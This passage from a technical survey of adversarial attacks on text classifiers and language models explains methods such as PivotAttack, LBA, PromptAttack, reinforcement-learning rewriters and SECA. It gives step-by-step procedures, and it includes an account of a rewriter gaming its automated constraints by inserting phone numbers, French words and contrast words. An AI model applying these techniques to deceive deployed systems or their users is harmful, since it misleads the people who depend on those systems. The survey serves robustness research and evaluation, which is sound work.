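The lead is about two points at most. On SST-2, LimeAttack's similarity was 96.4%, compared with 99% for three of its rivals, and its grammar-error score of 1.5 matched the best. Zhu and colleagues do not report perplexity.

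The limit on changed words seems to have helped validity. Two judges read 200 of the attack's film-review sentences and gave 76.7% of them the correct label, compared with 81.2% of the originals. They rated fluency at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the originals.

LimeAttack also flipped 25% of ChatGPT's answers and 61% of GPT-3's on 100 film-review sentences. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models with higher original accuracy are more robust. However, their published formula counts every wrong answer after the attack, including those that were wrong beforehand. If they applied it to all 100 sentences, the formula would make less accurate models look more vulnerable.

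### PivotAttack

LimeAttack scores each word separately, although a prediction may depend on several words together. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searches for a pivot set, a small group of words that, if left unchanged, should preserve the label under almost any change to the rest of the text. The attack then changes the words in this set.

To test a group of words, PivotAttack keeps them, masks others at random and checks whether the label stays the same. Suppose the film review stays "positive" in 70% of masked copies that keep "superb", and in 90% of those that keep both "superb" and "moved". If the threshold is 85%, only the pair passes, so these two words form the pivot set. The same two words could not be restored in the earlier example, which started from the other side of the boundary.

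The difficulty is to find the best group with few queries. PivotAttack treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, the problem of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines without knowing their payouts. Each candidate group is a machine, and each query about a masked copy is one play. The attack works as follows:

1. Query a few randomly masked copies of the text. If the label looks too stable to flip, give up and save the remaining queries.
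2. For each word, estimate how often the label survives when that word stays. Spend most queries on the candidates that are hardest to rank.
3. Add the best word to the pivot set. Repeat until the set passes the threshold or the search has used 80% of the budget.
4. Replace each pivot word with one of its 50 nearest synonyms, choosing the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.
5. If queries remain, try the other words too.

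The bandit algorithm has a mathematical guarantee, but the paper's settings make it nearly useless. It guarantees only at least a 15% chance that the chosen group's survival rate is within 90 percentage points of the best group's. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Against an older type of neural network, pivot words helped, but random words were enough for most of the flips. Replacing the pivot set with random words lowered the flip rate from 50.6% to 46% on film-review sentences and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp.

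Liang and colleagues tested BERT and two small language models, Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). "Zero-shot" models received only instructions, while the fine-tuned model had further training on each task. The table shows flip rates with a budget of 100 queries and, in brackets, the share of words changed.

| Task | BERT | Gemma 3, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
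|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.7% (1.0%) | 39.8% (0.6%) | 16.1% (1.0%) | 3.9% (1.6%) |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 15.5% (2.2%) | 34.9% (1.2%) | 21.8% (1.7%) | 6.5% (2.0%) |
| MR | 47.5% (5.9%) | 62.2% (4.8%) | 44.1% (6.4%) | 32.1% (6.4%) |
| SST-2 | 30.6% (6.4%) | 54.6% (5.9%) | 52.6% (6.1%) | 29.6% (6.4%) |
| Yahoo | 39.7% (1.9%) | 88.7% (1.0%) | 93.5% (1.1%) | 46.2% (1.2%) |

The zero-shot results on Yahoo are weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness because the two models classified only 20% and 24% of the questions correctly before the attack. Gemma's flip rate of 88.7% therefore amounts to about 17 in every 100 questions. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on every task and lowered its flip rate, most of all on Yelp and Amazon.

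PivotAttack had the highest flip rate in most comparisons, but often by a small margin. On fine-tuned Qwen2.5, it led LimeAttack by 0.2 points on Yelp and 2.1 on MR. On BERT, it flipped 25.8% of predictions on SNLI, 47.7% on matched MNLI and 54.8% on mismatched MNLI. These rates are all lower than the ones Zhu and colleagues report for LimeAttack at the same budget, so differences in set-up between papers can affect flip rates more than the choice of attack.

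In question answering, PivotAttack could use up to 300 queries and change up to 20% of the words. It reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 58% to 35% and changed 12.8% of the words on average.

Liang and colleagues measured text quality only on Yelp with BERT. Their attack had a similarity of 99.5% and a grammar-error score of 0.31. All eight attacks scored between 99.3% and 99.5% for similarity, so that measure hardly separates them, and two other attacks had fewer grammar errors. Perplexity is again missing.

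Attacks with similar flip rates can flip different texts. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) therefore runs three attacks in a fixed order on a shared budget. If one fails to find a flip within the limits on changed words and similarity, the next starts again from the original text. An evolutionary search on 100 film-review sentences picks the order from 210 possible sequences. Chen and colleagues report that the chosen sequence also beats the individual attacks on other datasets and models.

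### LBA

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, keep the random start but change how the attack spends its queries afterwards. HQA-Attack must query the victim about each synonym it considers. LBA first estimates whether a candidate is worth a query:

1. Flip the label with random synonyms and put back the original words that the flip doesn't need.
2. Pick one of the changed positions at random and propose a random synonym.
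3. Score the new text without querying the victim.
4. Accept or reject it at random, with better scores making acceptance more likely. A rejected text costs no query.
5. Query the victim about an accepted text and continue from it. If it flips the label, record which position changed and try again to restore original words.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

LBA adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. It sometimes accepts a worse text, which lets it revisit earlier choices.

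The score multiplies two parts. One favours positions where changes have often produced flips, using a softmax of the counts. If three positions have produced 3, 1 and 0 flips, their values are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The other part measures quality:

Q = 0.25 · similarity + 0.50 · reduction in changed words + 0.15 · grammar + 0.10 · perplexity

As published, the perplexity term would reward less fluent text, which is probably an error in the formula.

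Both parts help LBA change fewer words. On film-review sentences, it changed 14.0% of the words with both parts, 16.6% with only the quality part, and 19.6% with only the flip counts.

### What extra queries buy

Guo and colleagues compared LBA with HQA-Attack on BERT at three budgets per task. The table shows the smallest and largest budgets, with HQA-Attack's result first in each pair. Both methods have the same flip rate because they share the random start.

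| Task | Queries | Flip rate | Words changed | Similarity | Increase in grammar errors | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 25.2 / 14.0% | 0.761 / 0.848 | 2.31 / 1.47% | 344 / 209 |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 14.4 / 12.1% | 0.874 / 0.874 | 1.51 / 0.88% | 208 / 194 |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 33.7 / 14.3% | 0.718 / 0.850 | 2.45 / 0.74% | 585 / 293 |
| AG News | 300 | 87.7% | 14.9 / 12.7% | 0.865 / 0.865 | 1.03 / 0.35% | 293 / 278 |
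| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 23.7 / 8.2% | 0.794 / 0.926 | 2.76 / 1.05% | 284 / 105 |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 12.9 / 6.6% | 0.900 / 0.942 | 1.60 / 0.76% | 168 / 97 |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 17.9 / 4.2% | 0.864 / 0.973 | 2.07 / 0.49% | 212 / 90 |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 10.1 / 3.7% | 0.929 / 0.977 | 1.15 / 0.47% | 153 / 88 |

The query budget is therefore part of the trade-off, along with flip rate, fluency and similarity. On Yelp, tripling HQA-Attack's budget added only 2.5 points to the flip rate but raised similarity from 0.794 to 0.900 and cut perplexity by about 40%. The gains shrink as the budget grows. On film-review sentences, going from 50 to 100 queries raised HQA-Attack's similarity by 0.092, but going from 100 to 150 added only 0.020.

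LBA's advantage is largest when the query budget is small. HQA-Attack catches up in similarity at the largest budget on the two datasets of short texts, but not on the longer reviews, even with 600 or 1,000 queries.

For attacks that start from the original text and limit the number of changed words, extra queries mainly raise the flip rate. LimeAttack flipped 29.2% of film-review sentences with 100 queries and 39.3% with 1,000, while the share of words changed stayed at about 6%. Its flip rate is not directly comparable with LBA's 93.6% at 100 queries, because LBA does not limit the number of changed words and changed 12.4% of them.

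Similarity scores from different papers are not comparable either. HQA-Attack's similarity on film-review sentences is 0.742 with 1,000 queries in its own paper but 0.874 with 150 queries in the LBA paper, although both papers name the same sentence encoder.

Queries cost money, and Guo and colleagues point out that sending many similar inputs can also expose an attacker. The attack in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) never queries the victim model.

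LBA also works on larger language models with few queries, though the quality of its texts drops. With 50 queries per film-review sentence, it flipped 89.6% of Llama 2's answers at a similarity of 0.832 and 71.7% of GPT-4o's at 0.786. On GPT-4o, it changed 19.8% of the words, and perplexity reached 308.

### Checking the meaning with GPT-4o

Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the texts made against BERT at the smallest budgets and asked it to label each text and say whether it fully understood the content. HQA-Attack's result is again listed first in each pair.

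| Task | GPT-4o's accuracy on originals | Correct label after attack | Fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 62.4 / 66.2% | 32.8 / 38.0% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 73.2 / 87.4% | 13.1 / 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 92.6 / 94.7% | 24.4 / 32.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 89.3 / 91.9% | 49.8 / 68.0% |

If GPT-4o's labels are right, LBA's valid flip rate is about 60% on film-review sentences, 68% on news, 92% on Yelp and 80% on IMDB. LBA's similarity was 0.85 on both film-review sentences and news, yet the correct label stayed the same for far more of the news texts. One misleading word can reverse the sentiment of a short sentence, but several usually don't change the topic of a news story.

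Many texts that kept their label were still hard to read. Fewer than one in six of the news texts were fully understandable to GPT-4o, though Guo and colleagues give no figure for the original texts. In one restaurant review, LBA replaced "notch" in "top notch" with "buttocks".

Human readers gave similar results. Ten volunteers correctly labelled 70.4% of LBA's film-review sentences, made with 100 queries each, and 90.6% of its longer reviews, made with 700. The figures for HQA-Attack were 65.2% and 88.3%. In Liu and colleagues' original study of HQA-Attack, which apparently used 1,000 queries per text, they were 87.4% and 88.6%. The two studies differ widely only on the short sentences, where their query limits also differed most. Different volunteers could explain part of that gap, but it suggests that extra queries can help adversarial texts keep their correct label for human readers,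 as well as raise similarity scores.

More queries cannot remove every fault, because these attacks only swap individual words. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) identifies this as a shared limit of earlier label-only methods. For example, if no synonym for "notch" fits after "top", the attack has to replace the whole phrase.

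## Language models that rewrite the input

Unlike attacks that swap single words, a language model can replace a whole phrase such as "top notch", reorder a sentence or split it in two, and still produce natural English. In a typical attack, the model generates whole rewrites, filters remove those that stray too far from the original meaning, and the victim model's outputs determine which of the rest are kept. iFlip, described earlier, uses a similar loop to produce counterfactuals.

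For the film review "The film starts slowly, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me", a rewriter might propose "It takes a while to get going, but superb acting and a moving ending make up for it" or "The acting is superb, but the film is slow." The second version omits the praise for the ending and finishes on a complaint, so a good filter would reject it. Rewriting depends more on the filter than word swapping does, because a rewriter can change the whole text, while a word-swap attack keeps most of it.

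### Asking the victim to write the attack

Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, introduced PromptAttack, which asks the victim model to write the text that will mislead it. The request has three parts:

1. The original input, with its correct label.
2. The objective, which asks for a new text that keeps the meaning but should receive a different label.
3. The guidance, which describes one kind of edit and tells the model to return only the new text.

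The table shows how often each of the nine possible edits flipped GPT-3.5's answer on film-review sentences, first with the plain instruction and then with five worked examples added to the guidance.

| Level | Edit | Plain | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Put typos in up to two words | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| | Change up to two letters | 17.8% | 18.9% |
| | Add up to two characters at the end | 3.9% | 5.5% |
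| Word | Replace up to two words with synonyms | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| | Delete up to two unimportant words | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| | Add up to two neutral words | 21.7% | 33.7% |
| Sentence | Add a random social-media handle | 22.4% | 25.8% |
| | Paraphrase | 10.4% | 39.2% |
| | Change the sentence structure | 17.6% | 48.9% |

Replacing words with synonyms, the basis of most word-level attacks, worked worst with the plain instruction. TextFooler and similar attacks test many synonyms on the victim model, while PromptAttack gets one rewrite of the input per instruction.

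A fidelity filter then checks each text. Character and word edits may change at most 15% of the words. Every text must also have a BERTScore of about 0.93 or more, which is the average for the texts in *Adversarial GLUE* on the same task. If a text doesn't pass the filter, PromptAttack submits the original instead, so the attack fails. The full attack tries all nine edits and keeps the successful text with the highest BERTScore.

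The targets were two Llama 2 models and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, all far weaker than current models. The table shows flip rates for the full attack without examples, before and after filtering.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 99.4% → 66.8% | 99.3% → 70.4% | 89.2% → 56.0% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 47.4% → 23.8% | 71.5% → 48.7% | 50.1% → 37.0% |
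| MNLI, matched | 88.0% → 63.1% | 91.5% → 69.9% | 58.5% → 44.0% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 87.0% → 70.8% | 91.0% → 72.1% | 55.4% → 43.5% |
| RTE (entailment) | 52.3% → 34.8% | 51.5% → 39.6% | 43.9% → 34.3% |
| QNLI (matching questions with answers) | 56.2% → 45.6% | 89.0% → 78.4% | 62.3% → 40.4% |

The unfiltered rates on film reviews are close to 100%, perhaps because the objective is a text that should receive the other label, and the easiest way to write one is to reverse the review's opinion. Xu and colleagues themselves call unfiltered rates meaningless.

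The filtered rates probably still include invalid flips. Kassem and Saad (2024) point out in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* that BERTScore gives "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" a high similarity score. Sentence-level edits can also change any number of words.

The worked examples raised GPT-3.5's average filtered flip rate across the tasks from 42.5% to 48.3%, but lowered Llama 2 7B's from 50.8% to 40.1%. Llama 2 7B copied the arrow that separated the two halves of each example, and the filter rejected many of the results. The wording of the classification task had an even larger effect. On mismatched MNLI, Llama 2 7B's flip rate ranged from 50.6% to 93.6% across four descriptions of the task.

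A model other than the victim can write the attack. When given examples, GPT-3.5 wrote texts against itself that flipped 48.3% of its own answers and 73.8% of Llama 2 13B's.

### Rewarding a rewriter for flips

PromptAttack's rewriter receives no feedback on which of its texts succeed. Reinforcement learning provides this feedback. The rewriter produces a paraphrase, a program computes a reward from the victim's score and the filter results, and an update makes paraphrases with high rewards more likely.

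Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, start with T5, a language model that already paraphrases well, and use this reward:

r = max( 0, min( 10, 35 · δ · V ) )

V is the fall in the victim's probability for the correct label, and δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every constraint and 0 otherwise. If a rewrite of the film review passes every constraint and lowers the probability of "positive" from 95% to 75%, V is 0.2 and the reward is 7. If it breaks even one constraint, the reward is 0, however far the probability falls. A paraphrase that passes every constraint and lowers the probability by 29 points or more gets the maximum reward of 10, even if the victim's predicted label stays the same.

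The update subtracts the average reward for other paraphrases of the same text, so a paraphrase becomes more likely only if its reward is above that average. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the rewriter's word probabilities move away from those of the original paraphraser. This penalty is meant to keep the text coherent.

Three of the constraints rely on other models. They require less than a 20% probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original, a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and at least a 50% probability that the sentence is acceptable English. In testing, the rewriter produces 48 paraphrases of each text, and the attack succeeds if at least one passes all the constraints and flips the label.

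| Task | Untrained paraphraser | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| Financial news (sentiment) | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Question types, BERT victim | 42.2% | 95.8% |

The first two rows give the best of three runs, and results varied widely between runs. The best rates in the paper's text, 61.9% for film reviews and 82.0% for financial news, are lower than those in its table.

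Token-replacement attacks under the same constraints needed more queries to match the rewriter. On film reviews, TextFooler flipped 67.7% with an average of 52 queries, and the strongest attack flipped 93.9% with 976.

### How a rewriter exploits weak constraints

The rewriter learns to satisfy the constraints as a program measures them, not always as their designers intended. During training, it cut sentences short, repeated phrases, inserted phone numbers, switched a few words into French and wrote double negatives. It also learned to soften a review by adding "although" at the start or "nonetheless" at the end.

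Roth and colleagues added two constraints in response. One keeps the new text's length within 30 characters of the original's, and the other bans contrast words at the start or end unless the original has them there. They relied on the existing constraints to block the other tricks, but these missed some bad texts. The finished rewriter also inserted the same phrases into many texts, much as a universal trigger attack does.

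Some of the reported successes are doubtful. In one example, the rewriter changes "Where" to "How" in a question about where to find a certain college, so the expected answer changes from a place to a method. The correct label therefore changes too, although the predicted label, "abbreviation", is still wrong.

In a small human check, 59% of the rewriter's financial texts kept their correct label, compared with 50% for the strongest token attack. Three of the paper's authors labelled texts based on 41 original sentences, without knowing which method had produced each text. The rewriter flipped about 80% of answers with the settings tested, so its valid flip rate was very roughly 47%. With the same settings, the untrained paraphraser kept the label every time but flipped only 13% of answers. Training therefore seems to have produced many more valid flips, but also many invalid ones.

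### Adding meaning to the reward

Kassem and Saad include meaning in the reward itself. They train a rewriter based on the language model FLAN-T5 to produce difficult examples for improving classifiers. Its reward is:

r = 0.5 · (1 − p) + 0.5 · MI

Here p is the probability the victim model assigns to the correct label. Mutual implication (MI) is the average of two entailment scores, one for whether the original implies the paraphrase and one for the reverse. MI should distinguish the iPad sentence from the laptop sentence, because neither implies the other.

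Summing the two parts is a weakness because success on one can make up for failure on the other. If the victim is certain of the correct label, an exact copy has p = 1 and MI = 1, so it scores 0.5. A complete reversal that fools the victim has p = 0 and MI = 0, and also scores 0.5. Both would score zero under Roth and colleagues' reward, provided the constraints catch the reversal. A text whose meaning drifts somewhat, with p = 0.1 and MI = 0.6, scores 0.75, while a more faithful one with p = 0.6 and MI = 0.95 scores 0.675. Kassem and Saad discard texts with an MI below 0.5 after training, and they name the single combined reward as a limitation.

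Five classifiers correctly labeled 35% to 42% of the trained rewriter's texts, compared with 63% to 90% of those from the same paraphraser before reinforcement learning. Style transfer, which rewrites texts in a different style, lowered accuracy further, to between 28% and 37%. But three annotators who judged small samples of rewritten film-review sentences found 72% of the trained rewriter's 36 texts valid, and only 32% of the 31 style-transfer texts.

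The trained rewriter's texts had an average mutual implication of about 0.90 but a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to 0.74. A strict similarity threshold could therefore reject good rewrites.

Training had a mixed effect on fluency. Against every victim, a grammar classifier accepted more of the trained rewriter's texts (86% to 87%) than of the untrained version's, but perplexity rose against three of the five victims. The researchers had removed all punctuation and capital letters from the input texts, which may explain why the perplexity scores of 303 to 493 look high for fluent English.

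### RL-ATTACK

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, applied reinforcement learning to token replacement. Their attacker is a BERT model that suggests replacement tokens, and training changes only 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. The reward is again a weighted sum:

r = α · (fall in the correct label's probability) + (1 − α) · similarity

Tuning α made little difference, so it was set to 1, which removes similarity from the reward. The attack finds up to three influential tokens in the second sentence of an entailment pair and tries up to 40 replacements for each. The table shows a BERT classifier's accuracy after the attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

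| Dataset | Trained attacker | Untrained BERT | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0% (13) | 5.7% (18) | 4.0% (60) |
| MNLI, matched | 0.9% (15) | 3.0% (14) | 9.6% (78) |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.8% (16) | 2.1% (32) | 8.3% (86) |

The untrained model already flips nearly all the answers, so training adds only one to four points. Training also raises similarity by 0.05 to 0.12, to between 0.65 and 0.73, even though similarity is not part of the reward. In one example, the attack replaces a final full stop with the letter "g", and the prediction changes from "entailment" to "neutral". A reader would see a typo and keep the original label. Other replacements could change the relation between the sentences, and Chen and colleagues do not measure grammar or collect human labels.

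### SECA

A search can also use the victim's scores without training the rewriter. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, look for natural rewordings of multiple-choice questions that lead a model to a wrong answer. Their search maximises the probability of one chosen wrong option, subject to the new question being equivalent to the original. It works as follows:

1. Ask a small, cheap language model for several rewordings of each current candidate.
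2. Query the victim, and keep the rewordings that make the wrong option more likely than the best candidate so far does.
3. Ask a stronger model whether each of these is equivalent to the original question.
4. Keep the equivalent ones that give the wrong option the highest probability.
5. Repeat until this probability is high enough or the search reaches its limit.

The stronger model checks only rewordings that already look useful, which saves money. It approves one only if it finds that each question implies the other and that the new one neither adds nor omits anything essential and keeps the same meaning and correct answer. In one example, the original question asks for the value of p in 24 = 2p, and the new one asks what p is if doubling it gives 24. The victim model then chooses 8 and invents a calculation to support it.

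Liang and colleagues used 347 questions for which every victim model originally gave the correct option the highest probability. An attack succeeded if at least one of 30 attempts produced a wrong option with a false or unfaithful explanation.

| Victim | Original question | SECA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

With 30 attempts, the Llama models often failed on the original question too, so the rewording accounts for only 18 to 32 percentage points of their error rates. SECA beat GCG on the same questions. Its reworded questions were nearly as fluent as the originals by perplexity, though they tended to be longer and use more varied words.

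The paper reports no rewordings that changed a question's meaning, but the model that checked for this had also approved the rewordings. One human judge agreed with only 77% of its approvals, and another with only 68%. The share of faulty questions may be even higher among the final attacks, because the search favours rewordings that change the victim's answer, and changing a question's meaning can change the answer.

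SECA needs the victim model's probabilities. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, replace them with a language model that scores each written answer for signs of error. The victim answers questions about a given document, and the attack may reword only the question. When the documents contradicted common knowledge, the method flipped 47% to 70% of faithful answers from five commercial models. The share of GPT-5-mini's answers that were faithful fell from 72% to 22%. On a dataset of easier questions with shorter documents, the method flipped 10% to 40% of faithful answers.

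Every accuracy is a multiple of two percentage points, so these figures probably rest on 50 questions per dataset, not the reported 100. In about 23% of the failures, the model declined to answer, hedged or said that it lacked information, which is less misleading than a false statement.

### Rewriting without any queries

Q-FAKER steers its rewriter with a surrogate, so it never contacts the victim while writing. Na and colleagues build the surrogate by adding a small classification layer, with about 1,000 trainable parameters, to GPT-2. The attack on one text then works as follows:

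1. Keep the first half of the original text.
2. Use the surrogate's gradient to shift GPT-2's internal state in the direction that makes the correct label less likely.
3. Combine the resulting next-token probabilities with GPT-2's ordinary ones, and draw the next token.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the text is as long as the original.

The gradient influences word choice indirectly, through the rewriter's state, so the texts are fluent. On product reviews, their average perplexity was 26, compared with 194 for PWWS and 1,281 for BERT-Attack, and they had slightly fewer grammar errors than the originals. Their similarity score was 0.75, lower than PWWS (0.85) and BERT-Attack (0.78).

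The flip rate depends heavily on the task. It was 43% and 55% on two datasets for detecting sensitive information, but 5% and 0.7% on two spam datasets. Attacks that need feedback from the victim mostly scored close to zero in this comparison, but they had ten queries per text, far fewer than they normally use. The attacker also has to know which task the victim performs.

It is unclear how much the steering contributes. In a test on another dataset, changing the weight of the steered probabilities had little effect on the flip rate. Keeping less than half of the original text raised the flip rate but sharply reduced similarity to the original. Some flips may therefore come from discarding half the text rather than from the steering. If the discarded half contained the sensitive information, the new prediction would be correct.

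Human labelling showed little sign of this problem. On one sensitive-information dataset, four people correctly labelled 82% of the rewritten texts and 84% of the originals. On a spam dataset, the figures were 94% and 97%. However, the 50 pairs from each dataset may include failed attacks, so these results do not directly measure how many flips are valid.

### Training cost and lack of variety

A trained rewriter uses few queries per text only because it has already used many in training. Roth and colleagues' runs took between 4 and 64 hours on one graphics processor. In each training round on film reviews, the rewriter produced 48 paraphrases for each of 3,339 training and validation texts, so scoring them could take about 160,000 queries. The trained rewriter uses about 930 fewer queries per text than the strongest token attack, so it would have to attack about 170 texts to make up for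 one round, and training can last for 100 rounds. The method suits someone who tests their own classifier on thousands of texts more than an outsider who pays for each query.

Training can also fail. Kassem and Saad's rewriter never learned to mislead one victim classifier on one dataset, and they had to leave out that result.

Even a well-trained rewriter tests only texts that it is likely to write. SECA's proposer may return the original question or several copies of the same rewording, so the method varies its instructions at random. Roth and colleagues penalised similar candidates to increase variety. At the strongest setting, the texts became less fluent and the best flip rate on film reviews fell from 85.5% to 66.0%. A separate penalty, which keeps the rewriter close to ordinary paraphrasing, narrows the search further. A token search can reach texts that no paraphraser would propose,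 although most are unreadable.

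## How flip rate, fluency and similarity trade off across tasks

Published attacks use different victim models, datasets and limits, so it is hard to tell from their results how much fluency or similarity an attacker must give up for a higher flip rate. The trade-off is clearer in a few studies that change one setting at a time or run many attacks on the same models.

### What a tighter limit does

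Suppose an attacker may change at most ε words of a review. Every text within two changes of the original is also within three, so raising ε from two to three keeps all the old options and adds new ones. If A(ε) is the set of allowed texts:

A(ε₁) ⊆ A(ε₂) whenever ε₁ ≤ ε₂

An attacker who could test every allowed text would flip at least as many answers under a looser limit as under a stricter one. The same is true of loosening a similarity or fluency threshold.

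A single rule can account for almost all of a drop in flip rate. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer, the single-character attack, on film-review sentences under rules taken from research on typo correction. The attack could change each word only once, could not change first or last letters or words of fewer than four characters, and could use only lowercase letters. These rules reduced the flip rate from 100% to 96.7% on an ordinary BERT classifier and from 100% to 1.0% on a classifier designed to withstand typos. On the second classifier, dropping only the lowercase rule brought the rate back to 98.1%, while dropping the rule on short words changed nothing.

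A real search tests only a small part of what a limit allows, so a tighter limit can make success more likely if it mostly removes versions that don't flip the label. Suppose a loose limit allows 1,000 versions of a review, of which 20 flip the label. A tighter limit keeps 100 of them, of which 10 flip it. An attacker who tests ten versions at random finds a flip about 18% of the time under the loose limit and 67% of the time under the tight one. With 1,000 queries, the attacker could test every version and would succeed under either limit.

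This may explain some earlier results that seem to contradict the rule. Adaptive Greedy Local Search, the attack on question-answering models, flipped fewer answers when its similarity threshold was lower. FluentPrompt's classification prompts became more accurate with a fluency penalty.

A looser limit can also reduce the number of valid flips a search finds. Every valid flip is still available, but a search guided only by the victim's loss may find an invalid one first.

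### The Pareto front

The table shows four invented attacks on the same classifier.

| Attack | Flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.75 | 400 |
| B | 80% | 0.85 | 200 |
| C | 70% | 0.80 | 250 |
| D | 40% | 0.95 | 80 |

Attack B is better than C on all three measures, so there is no reason to use C if only these measures matter. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so B dominates C. The attacks that no other attack dominates, here A, B and D, form the Pareto front. Among these, someone looking for as many errors as possible might choose A, while someone who needs texts that readers will accept might choose D.

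Which methods are on the front depends on which measures are included. Adding query count would put C on the front too if C needed 50 queries per text and B needed 1,000.

A weighted sum of the measures can miss part of the front. If B flipped only 60% of answers, it would still be on the front for flip rate and similarity, because A has lower similarity and D has a lower flip rate. But the midpoint between A and D has a flip rate of 67.5% at B's similarity of 0.85, so either A or D would score higher than B whatever weight the attacker gives to similarity. The attacker would select B by choosing the highest flip rate with a similarity of at least 0.85.

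### Raising the weight on similarity

*Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* shows the trade-off within a single method. Its attack, S2B2, rewrites whole sentences using the target classifier's class probabilities and, like SPARTA, searches the latent space of an autoencoder. It tests 20 texts in each of 50 rounds, for a total of 1,000 queries.

The loss is a margin loss with κ = 0 plus GBDA's similarity penalty, λ · (1 − R), where R is BERTScore recall. The experiment attacked RoBERTa with λ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. As λ rose, the flip rate fell and similarity increased. The researchers measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which is not part of the loss, so the increase was not limited to the metric the attack optimized. They considered λ values of 0.5 and 1 the best compromises.

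A perfect search would always show this pattern in its loss. Let ℓ₁ and ρ₁ be the attack loss and distance of the best text at weight λ₁, and ℓ₂ and ρ₂ those at a larger weight λ₂. Each text is the best at its own weight, so:

ℓ₁ + λ₁ρ₁ ≤ ℓ₂ + λ₁ρ₂

ℓ₂ + λ₂ρ₂ ≤ ℓ₁ + λ₂ρ₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(ρ₂ − ρ₁) ≤ 0, so the distance cannot grow as the weight rises. The first inequality then implies that the attack loss cannot fall. A real search may not find the best text at either weight, so its distance can grow or its attack loss can fall.

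Changing λ trades flip rate against similarity, but improving the search with better feedback can raise both. On AG News with BERT as the victim, the full search flipped 81.2% of answers at a similarity of 0.72. Random draws from the same autoencoder, with no feedback from the victim, flipped 69.1% at a similarity of 0.66.

On their own, the results for the six attacks in the main comparison suggest no trade-off between flip rate, fluency and similarity. Against BERT on film and service reviews, S2B2 had the highest flip rate and similarity, the lowest perplexity and the fewest new grammar errors, though two of the other five attacks use no queries. On film reviews, S2B2 flipped 62.2% of answers at a similarity of 0.65 and a perplexity of 99. MAYA-score, which had the next highest flip rate, flipped 54.7% at a similarity of 0.46 and a perplexity of 116.

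It is unclear which λ produced these results. The paper states that its comparison of search methods left out the similarity term, yet S2B2's figures there are identical to those in the main comparison. The evaluation also uses only automatic measures, so some of the flips may be invalid.

### Ten attacks on five tasks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with ten other attacks, including the faster Charmer-Fast, on the same five BERT classifiers. Charmer needs only the classifier's scores. For each edit, it tries inserting a space or replacing a character with one at every possible position, and picks the 20 positions where this disrupts the classifier most. It then tries every character at those positions and keeps the most effective change. On film-review sentences, each edit takes about 214 queries to rank the positions and 1,120 to test the changes. Successful attacks made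 1.47 character edits on average, so they needed roughly 2,000 queries each. Charmer-Fast tests characters only at the top-ranked position.

The tasks are film-review sentiment (SST-2), matching questions with answers (QNLI), entailment (MNLI and RTE) and news topic classification (AG News). TextGrad, CWBA and GBDA use gradients. DeepWordBug and TextBugger put typos into important words, and an earlier typo attack by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton tries characters one at a time. The table shows flip rates, with GPT-2 perplexity in brackets. A dagger marks results on the Pareto front for these two measures.

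| Attack | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI | RTE | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 83.4% (296) † | 48.1% (124) | 97.5% (715) † | 76.6% (747) | 46.7% (193) |
| BAE | 66.4% (351) | 40.0% (60) † | 70.0% (360) | 64.7% (259) † | 17.1% (78) † |
| BERT-Attack | 69.6% (347) | 70.2% (102) † | 92.4% (290) † | 68.0% (443) | 29.9% (118) † |
| TextFooler | 95.2% (539) † | 80.6% (211) | 92.3% (577) | 79.6% (972) | 79.0% (334) |
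| TextGrad | 94.0% (335) † | 77.4% (182) | 93.7% (360) † | 81.8% (532) † | 85.9% (298) |
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% (700) | 71.6% (257) | 84.9% (989) | 65.7% (556) | 60.5% (483) |
| TextBugger | 68.5% (397) | 75.8% (201) | 85.4% (666) | 74.1% (439) † | 50.9% (225) |
| CWBA | 72.9% (1,207) | – | – | – | 86.7% (758) |
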